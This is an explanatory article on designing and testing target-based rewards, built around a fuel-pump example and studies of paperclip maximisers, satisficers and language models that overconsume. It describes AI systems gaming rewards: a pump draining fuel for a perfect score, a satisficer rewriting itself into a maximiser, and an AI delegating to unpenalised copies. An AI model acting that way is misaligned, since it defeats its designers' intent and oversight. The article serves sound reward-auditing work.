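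Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above its target of 5. The network's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover. This may be entirely because the network had never encountered a level of 20 before, but the formula could also have contributed. A level stuck 15 units off target adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the root. Bringing another level from 2 units off target to 1 then earns only 0.03 points, compared with 3 points when the other levels are all on target.

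Dulberg and colleagues also tested an agent with a separate learner for each need, and it kept the other three levels steady. A plain sum of squared errors would at least leave the reward for correcting errors in those levels unchanged, because a constant error cancels when the new drive is subtracted from the old. This matters when an agent might have a broken sensor or a target it can't reach.

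An agent with a limited need can still consume without limit if it is rewarded for the effect it expects instead of the effect it gets. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste, before digesting it, and therefore overestimate saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Suppose an agent with a single need is 4 units short, expects each sip to supply 1 unit, and is rewarded for the expected drop in its squared shortfall. The first sip earns 4² − 3² = 7 points. The sip supplies nothing, so the agent is still 4 units short and the next sip earns another 7. Calculating the reward from the level measured afterwards removes this incentive.

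Training an agent to keep its own needs in range doesn't make it considerate. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents that both needed food, but only one could get it. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any, even if it could observe that its partner was hungry. It learned to share once the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. A target limits how much such an agent takes for itself, but the designer has to include other people's needs separately.

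### Why concave scores favour balance

A score is concave if each extra unit adds no more than the one before. It has diminishing returns, a stricter condition, if each extra unit adds less. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units of effort between goals A and B, and each unit of effort produces one unit of progress.

| Effort on A and B | Sum of progress | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
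| 8 and 2 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.5 |

The plain sum is the same for every split of effort, so the agent can ignore one goal entirely. If effort on A becomes twice as productive, the plain sum is highest when the agent puts all its effort into A. The sum of the square roots is highest when the agent still puts a third of its effort into B.

If two tanks are together 10 litres short of their targets, an absolute penalty of one point per litre totals 10 points whether one tank lacks all 10 litres or each lacks 5. A squared penalty totals 100 points in the first case and 50 in the second. A penalty therefore favours balance only if it gets steeper with distance from the target.

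Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, apply this to agents that have to weigh a task against safety. They compare each outcome with a value of zero for doing nothing, transform the result for each goal and then add up the transformed values. One of their functions converts a result x into

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

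An action that gains 10 on one goal and loses 2 on another scores 2.4 − 6.4 = −4, so the agent does nothing. A plain sum would give +8. In the paper's tests in small simulated worlds, an agent using this function learned faster than one using an earlier method with a fixed safety threshold.

Changing the units can reverse such a decision. If the designer measures both goals in units ten times as large, the same action gains 1 and loses 0.2. Its score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, so the agent takes it. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment with rewards scaled from a hundredth to a hundred times their original size. As with slopes, a designer who uses a concave score has to decide what size of loss on one goal is as bad as a given loss on another.

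### The exact-paperclips argument

A concave score affects how an agent divides its effort among the goals in its reward, but doesn't necessarily limit its total effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of an AI that makes paperclips. If an AI that maximises paperclips would use up the world's resources, it seems safer to ask for a fixed number, or any number within a range.

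According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom thinks this would fail. The AI's senses and memory might be wrong about whether it has filled the order, so a sensible reasoner would never put the chance of failure at exactly zero. The AI could therefore keep improving its expected score, for instance by building a huge computer to check for mistakes.

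Suppose an order for exactly a million paperclips is worth 1 point if the number is right and nothing otherwise. After the first count, the chance of an undiscovered mistake is 1 in 100, and each recount divides this chance by ten because the AI can fix any mistake it finds. The first recount adds 0.009 points to the expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If recounts carry no penalty, the AI always gains by doing another.

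The pump with a shortfall penalty had no finite aim point for much the same reason. A penalty on surplus litres gave it one, but a penalty on surplus paperclips does not stop the recounts, because recounting adds no paperclips. A tolerance band lowers the initial chance of failure but does not eliminate it. A squared penalty also penalises variance, which gives the AI a similar reason to keep improving its control.

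The argument depends on three assumptions about the AI:

- **It acts on any improvement in its expected score, however small.** An agent that learns by trial and error may not, because training can't detect a gain of a billionth of a point.
- **It has no better use for the resources.** An agent with several unmet targets has other things to do. Once it has met them all, it can return to checking, unless checking uses up something that it also has to keep in range.
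- **It has unlimited time.** If the order is for a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can change the result. Before midnight it may still use everything it can reach.

### Charging for effort

The most direct response is to deduct points for checking. If each recount loses the AI 0.0001 points, only the first two are worthwhile, so it stops with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake. The pump's penalty of 0.03 points a litre worked the same way.

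Penalising effort works only if the penalty covers all the effort that the AI causes. If the AI does both recounts itself, it loses 0.0002 points for the effort and another 0.0001 for the remaining risk. Suppose it could instead start a copy of itself without the effort penalty, and lose only 0.0001 points for doing so. The copy would recount until the risk was practically zero, so by delegating, the AI would lose about 0.0001 points in total instead of 0.0003.

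A designer could close this gap by penalising the AI for all the resources its copies and helpers use. But the designer would then have to measure all the resources used as a result of the AI's actions, which is close to the problem that side-effect penalties try to solve. The penalty is easier to enforce if the AI runs on a fixed allowance of computing power and cannot acquire more.

### Whether a satisficer stays one

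Another proposal is an agent that looks for a good enough plan instead of the best one, which economists call satisficing. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected output of at least 9 paperclips. A 90 per cent chance of 10 paperclips meets this threshold, so the agent does not need to recount them.

Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximiser. A maximiser's expected output is never lower than a satisficer's, so becoming one is a way to reach the threshold. If finding a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer may rewrite itself first and then search for the plan as a maximiser.

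A comment under his post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, who is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse them and get 10, for an expected prize of exactly 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by changing how she decides.

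If Sally could commit to refusing the 9, she would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong agrees but replies that she would then be acting like a maximiser. Another commenter points out that such an agent still differs from a maximiser when several complete plans pass the threshold, because it can choose among them by some other rule. A satisficer may therefore become a maximiser, and how likely this is depends on how easily it can rewrite itself and how it chooses among acceptable plans.

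The effect of a threshold also depends on whether it applies to expected or actual output. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips has an expected output of 10, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 on expected output would accept it, despite a 99.9 per cent chance of getting nothing. If the reward is instead capped at 9 paperclips, the same gamble has an expected reward of 0.009, but Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that maximises a capped reward.

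Another commenter suggests a two-sided version, with a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent would not turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, because that would push the number above 11. Armstrong answers that the agent is already a maximiser, but of a score with an upper limit. That is true, but this score gives the agent no reason to keep checking once its expectation is between 8 and 11, because it already has the highest possible score.

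Requiring the agent to keep the expectation in that range forever would give it a reason to avoid new evidence, which could lower its score but never raise it. The same problem comes up in the discussion under Armstrong's post for an ordinary satisficer, which might blind itself or switch itself off.

Having many targets does not by itself answer the argument. Armstrong notes that a designer can rewrite several thresholds as one by requiring the smallest margin to be above zero. The commenter who had proposed several goals replied that each additional goal makes it harder for an extreme plan to meet them all while ruining something nobody listed. This is plausible for unlisted things that depend on the listed ones, but the extra goals are not guaranteed to protect the rest.

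### Agents with aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops the idea of a target for the expected result. The designer lists several measures of the outcome and a bounded set of acceptable values for them, called the aspiration set. The agent must choose a policy whose expected totals fall inside the set. It chooses among these policies by separate performance and safety criteria. It never combines the measures into a single score.

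For the pump, an aspiration set might be 95 to 105 litres delivered, using 10 to 12 units of energy. A recount that doesn't change the expected delivery or energy use brings the pump no closer to these ranges, so its main goal doesn't encourage endless checking.

An expected value can fall inside the target set even when no actual result does, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out, as they did when the penalty applied to the pump's average fill. The designer also needs either a criterion that favours consistent fills or a limit on each fill.

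The method as published also assumes that the agent has a complete model of its task and can always observe the true state. This leaves out the hardest part of Bostrom's example, in which the AI keeps checking because it can't be sure how many paperclips exist. The method might still work when the agent is uncertain, since its aspiration is for an expected value.

The reply to Armstrong depends on the safety criteria. A powerful helper that delivers 100 litres on average would meet the aspiration just as well as the pump alone, so the criteria have to rule such helpers out. If the agent maximises a safety score, any mistake in that score could make the design fail.

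*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It studies objectives that are fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises almost any such objective causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A penalty for missing or exceeding a target also depends on an outcome, so it isn't exempt, and a target such as a million paperclips reveals very little about what else people value.

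In Marklund and colleagues' model, when several outcomes score equally well, the agent picks among them by their position on a fixed list, regardless of what the designer would prefer. A tolerance band or a capped reward creates many such ties, which the aspiration method aims to settle more safely. But if its safety criteria also depend only on outcomes, the same problem can recur. Marklund and colleagues do not analyse criteria based on actions, such as staying close to what a person would do. They suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, and show that the right limit can avoid catastrophe and produce useful results.

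### Language models with one target and with two

These arguments concern agents that pursue their objective competently. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models keep to a target. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, 10 trials each of 100 steps on every task. At each step, the model read the current levels and its rewards as text, then replied with the amounts to consume. Random events raised or lowered the levels. The rewards penalised levels above or below the target.

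Both models largely succeeded with a single target. With two independent targets, they often began well but then consumed far too much of one quantity and usually did not recover. The paper includes three such runs by GPT-4o mini.

| Run | What the model did with quantity B | Distance above target at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 6 | Mostly raised its consumption by 5 at a time, from 10 at step 29 to 325 at step 99 | 10,978 |
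| Trial 4 | Stayed within 9 units of the target around step 40, then kept consuming, often 3 or 4 units a step | 227 |
| Trial 2 | Let a surplus of 48 fall to about 31, then consumed 5 units a step | 131 |

In all three runs, the model finished within 5 units of the target for A, the other quantity. These runs don't fit Pihlakas and Kuriakose's statement that the models neglected one objective while overdoing the other. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes the same experiments and says more carefully that neglect happened sometimes.

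Neglect was clearer in a different task, in which the model could divide 10 units a step between two open-ended goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have produced the same sum of 1,230, so a plain sum would not have shown the neglect, but the rewards shown to the model did penalise it. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, though in one trial with the hint GPT-4o mini still abandoned one goal by the sixth step.

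### What might explain the failures

The researchers offer several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when a task is confusing, have trouble tracking two goals at once, or drift into unusual internal states during long repetition. They may also copy the pattern of their earlier answers instead of responding to the current situation.

The steady increases in trial 6 fit the last explanation best. A model trying to maximise quantity B could have requested 325 units at step 31, since the task accepted that amount later. The model in this trial instead requested 15, then 20, then 25, as if continuing a number sequence. This is only an inference from one run, and copying explains less well why consumption began to rise. Nobody examined the models' internals, so the experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

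The researchers chose the excerpts to illustrate failures and gave no overall scores, so the excerpts don't show how common the worst cases were. The excerpt from Claude 3.5 Haiku with two targets is much milder, with quantity B drifting to 15 units above its target while the model answered only with 0s and 7s. The results also come from two small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about larger or newer ones.

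The failures in BioBlue are not evidence that training on a two-sided reward fails, because BioBlue did not train either model on these rewards. The models only read them. The network in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment did adjust its behaviour to collect more reward, and it learned to hold four levels near their targets, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

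The trials show that describing a target to a language model, even with correct feedback at every step, may not be enough for a long task. A developer can add a simple check outside the model that blocks further consumption of any quantity already above its target. In trial 6, that check would have rejected the request at step 29 for 10 more units of quantity B, which was already 287 units too high.

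## Testing a target reward before relying on it

Several of the failures described so far follow from the formula alone, so a reviewer can find them by hand before training. Others appear only in the trained policy. The pump example, with a penalty of 3 points for each missing litre and 1 point for each surplus litre, can illustrate tests for both.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

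| Check | What a reviewer would look for in the pump's reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a method, such as keeping the valve wide open, instead of for the fill |
| Order of preference | A worse outcome with a higher score |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that scores well but that the customer would refuse |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in the trained pump that raises its score |
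| Missing attribute | A harm with no penalty, such as litres drained onto the ground |
| Redundant attribute | Two penalties for the same wasted litre |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that somebody adjusted until one algorithm did well |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run |

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 rewarded a way of driving instead of its results. One of them penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

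### Ranking outcomes by hand

The reviewer lists a handful of outcomes, ranks them without looking at the formula, and then calculates their scores. The list should include odd outcomes as well as ordinary misses. In this example, the reviewer thinks draining 10 litres onto the ground is worse than a fill 3 litres short, but better than a fill 10 litres short.

| Outcome | Reviewer's rank | Score from the tank level | Score from the litres pumped |
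|---|---|---|---|
| 100 litres in the tank | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 litres in the tank | 2 | −5 | −5 |
| 97 litres in the tank | 3 | −9 | −9 |
| 110 litres pumped, 10 of them drained | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 litres in the tank | 5 | −30 | −30 |

Scoring the tank level puts the drained fill level with a perfect one. Scoring the litres pumped gives the reviewer's order.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs tied only in the reward, and Y those tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

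(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The five outcomes make ten pairs. With the tank level, the two rankings agree on the order of seven pairs and disagree on two, and the remaining pair is tied in only one ranking, so the coefficient is (7 − 2)/√(10 × 9) = 0.53. With the litres pumped, it is 1.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between two rewards for a small simulated world. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. Ranking 12 runs gave nearly the same result as ranking 1,200, so the ranking need not take long. However, that result comes from one simple task, and the study did not count the time needed to make the ranking.

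The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a reviewer should also check the pairs on which the two rankings disagree. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a car earns 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 per cent chance of crashing then has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than take that trip. The coefficient is still 0.67, because the reward ranks the other five pairs correctly.

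Knox and colleagues found a more obvious error in real rewards when they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could test, all published between 2017 and 2020, gave the car that crashed a higher total. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simple example of how this happens. A car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3 points, while the parked car ends with 0.

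### Asking whether equal scores are equally bad

A reviewer can also start from the scores and look for different outcomes that lose the same number of points. Fills of 97 and 109 litres both lose 9 points, and fills of 90 and 130 both lose 30. The supplier may accept the first pair as equally bad but not the second, for instance if the tank holds 120 litres and the rest spills. The penalty should then become steeper above 120 litres. If the reward measures litres pumped, pumping 110 litres loses 10 points whether all of it stays in the tank or 10 litres are drained afterwards. If draining is worse, it needs a separate penalty.

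Ties between a certain outcome and a gamble test the penalty's attitude to risk. A fill that is always 3 litres short loses 9 points. A pump that delivers exactly 100 litres with probability p, and 90 litres otherwise, has the same expected loss when

30(1 − p) = 9, or p = 0.7.

The reward therefore gives a constant shortage of 3 litres the same average penalty as a 30 per cent chance of a 10-litre shortage. A customer whose machine stops below 95 litres would prefer the constant shortage. If the same weights multiplied the squared error, the constant shortage would have the same average penalty as a 9 per cent chance of a 10-litre shortage.

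Knox and colleagues used this test on the two driving rewards that had ranked the parked car correctly. They calculated how often a car could crash before its expected score fell to that of a parked car. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, the car could crash about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where such a standard does not apply.

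A realistic crash penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty to its full value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward reflects the risk that people would accept.

### Comparing an early stop with a full run

For every way a run can end, the reviewer should compare the total score for stopping there with the total score for carrying on, using the discount factor from training. The pump's single reward per fill passes easily, because stopping with an empty tank loses 300 points and a well-aimed fill loses about 5 on average.

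Suppose a programmer then applies the same penalty every second, and the pump delivers 10 litres a second. Without discounting, a perfect fill loses 270 points after the first second, 240 after the next, and 1,350 in all. If a fault can end the run after one second for an extra penalty of 50, that run loses only 320. The reviewer has found, before training anything, that the reward creates an incentive to trigger the fault.

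Some newer methods automate checks of this kind. *HERALD* (2026) tests rewards for language models that search and cite sources. It uses pairs of cases to see whether an answer that breaks a rule can score higher than one that follows it. According to its developer, audieleon's program *goodhart* applies 44 rules to a reward's settings and reports settings that can be exploited.

The opposite mistake is to penalise good behaviour. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends running an untrained agent's existing attempts through the reward's checks to see whether the checks reject legitimate actions. In its own data, the checks had marked 71 successful runs as violations, 26 of them wrongly. The pump's reviewer could do the same with last month's fills, looking for low scores on orders that satisfied the customer.

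### Tests for the trained pump

Once the pump has a policy, the reviewer should set the pass marks and then run six tests.

1. Start some runs below the target and others above it. If an attendant has already put 103 litres in the tank, the pump should add nothing.
2. Report the average undershoot and overshoot separately, along with the worst fills.
3. Raise and lower the target by 10 per cent. The average fill should move with it.
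4. Make the meter read 10 per cent high and then 10 per cent low, and weigh the tank to find the true fill.
5. Run the pump for far longer than in training and compare the last fills with the first, since the language models in BioBlue often began well and then drifted.
6. Compare the litres drawn from the supply with the litres in customers' tanks to find any discarded output. Also record how long the pump stands idle or runs below its capacity while orders are waiting.

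*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulation's random events. A separate rule decides whether the run passes. Because the random events are fixed, a reviewer can give two policies the same test.

The reviewer can't compare rewards by their scores, because each reward uses its own scale. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, tried 117 rewards for scheduling work on a factory floor and judged them all by waiting time and on-time delivery. In their published results, average waiting times ranged from 12.8 to 42.3 days. They did not test idle capacity, so a reviewer would need to add that measure.

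### A policy with zero average error that fails

The results in this table are invented. Each row gives averages over 1,000 fills, and all quantities are in true litres. The "well-aimed pump" averages 102.7 litres with a standard deviation of 4 when its meter is accurate, and leaves alone any tank already over the target.

| Test | Average error | Undershoot | Overshoot | Penalty | Penalty for a well-aimed pump | Litres drained |
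|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank starts empty | −6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Tank starts at 60 litres | +6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Tank starts at 103 litres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Average of the three starts** | **0** | **2.1** | **2.1** | **8.4** | **4.4** | **1.0** |
| Target of 110, starts empty | −16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 48.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Target of 90, starts empty | +4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0 |
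| Meter 10% high, starts empty | −14.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Meter 10% low, starts empty | +4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Last 1,000 of 100,000 fills, starts empty | −9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 27.0 | 5.1 | 0 |

The average error in the bold row is zero only because the pump underfills empty tanks and overfills half-full ones, and these errors cancel. Its penalty is almost twice that of a well-aimed pump. Even without this cancellation, an average error of zero would be a poor result for tanks that start below the target. Underfilling is penalized three times as heavily as overfilling, so the best average for these tanks is about 2.7 litres above the target.

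The last column shows that the pump drained 3 litres from the tank that starts at 103 litres. This gave it a penalty of zero, which looks like the best result in the table. A score better than a pump could achieve legitimately deserves as much attention as a bad one.

The tests with other targets show that the pump delivers 94 litres to an empty tank whether the target is 90, 100 or 110, so its good score at 90 is a coincidence. The low meter also makes the pump look better than it is, because the false reading leads it to pump about 10 litres more. This turns its usual shortage of 6 litres into a surplus of 4.4, which has a much smaller penalty. A reviewer who moved the target or the meter in only one direction might have passed the pump. Over the long run, the shortage grows from 6 litres to 9.

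These differences are too large to be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 4 litres, the average of 1,000 fills has a standard error of about 0.13 litres. With only ten fills it would be 1.3 litres, which could hide a real fault or suggest one that isn't there.

The reviewer still has to find out whether the reward or the training caused the bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a bad run, changing only the bad behaviour, and comparing the two scores. Draining the tank from 103 to 100 litres scores 0, while leaving it alone scores −3, so the reward encourages draining and needs a correction. Filling empty tanks to an average of 94 litres scores −18.8, while filling them to an average of 102.7 scores −5.1. The reward already favours the right fill in this case, so the designer should look for the fault in the training or in what the pump can observe.

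### Changing the reward after a failed test

When a designer sees short fills, raises the shortfall weight from 3 to 5 and trains again, Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. They accept changes to the reward if the agent's behaviour has revealed something about the task that the designer had missed, such as the harm of draining. But if the designer changes a correct weight to make up for an algorithm that learns poorly, the reward no longer describes the task.

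In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 per cent of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then tested whether trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Their simulated agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it could not eat while thirsty.

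Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate produced almost unrelated rankings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means an identical order. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

With the same reward, an agent stayed fed for 232,055 of a million steps when trained with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 when trained with A2C. This was among the most extreme results, so the gap was probably partly due to chance. In 30 further runs it was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

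The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the task and choose an algorithm. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of the 22 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. This is a fairly loose definition of overfitting, since the submitted reward had to do much worse with only one of the algorithms to count.

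More seriously, 53 per cent of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were in opposite corners. Most participants had judged how good each situation was by itself without adding up the rewards over a run. Under one participant's reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A reviewer should therefore rank whole runs instead of single moments.

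The study covers one small task, and most of its participants were students, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They still justify retraining the pump with a second algorithm and a different discount factor before approving its reward. The reviewer should also keep some test cases hidden from the designer, who could otherwise adjust the reward until it passed them.

Ranking runs by hand can replace some of this trial and error. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander without training any agents until the weights were final. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent if not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The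 coefficient saved little work, as designers who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

### Auditing the reward during training

A policy can also find a loophole after the first tests, so the reviewer needs records from the whole of training. These records need to cover more than the total reward, because in simulations reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), agents' reward kept rising while their share of correct answers eventually fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to save every run in full and record each part of the reward separately. For the pump, this means logging the undershoot, the overshoot and the litres drained.

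*Avalon-M1* (2026) audited training in 147 simulated environments every one to three days. It looked for large groups of runs with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the agent was giving one fixed answer, and checked the outputs of the three best runs in each environment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends inspecting earlier outputs as well as the latest high-scoring ones, because comparing versions can show when an unwanted behavior began.

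When the reward is itself a trained model, people can't find its faults by reading a formula, so researchers have begun to use other models to search for them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward and another to detect the exploits. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* found that a strong reward model sometimes favoured answers with needless spaces or made-up details.

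A simpler test is enough for the pump. Its fills vary by several litres, so it should almost never score exactly zero unless it is exploiting the reward. If the log contains hundreds of perfect scores, the reviewer should check the ground beside the tank for spills.
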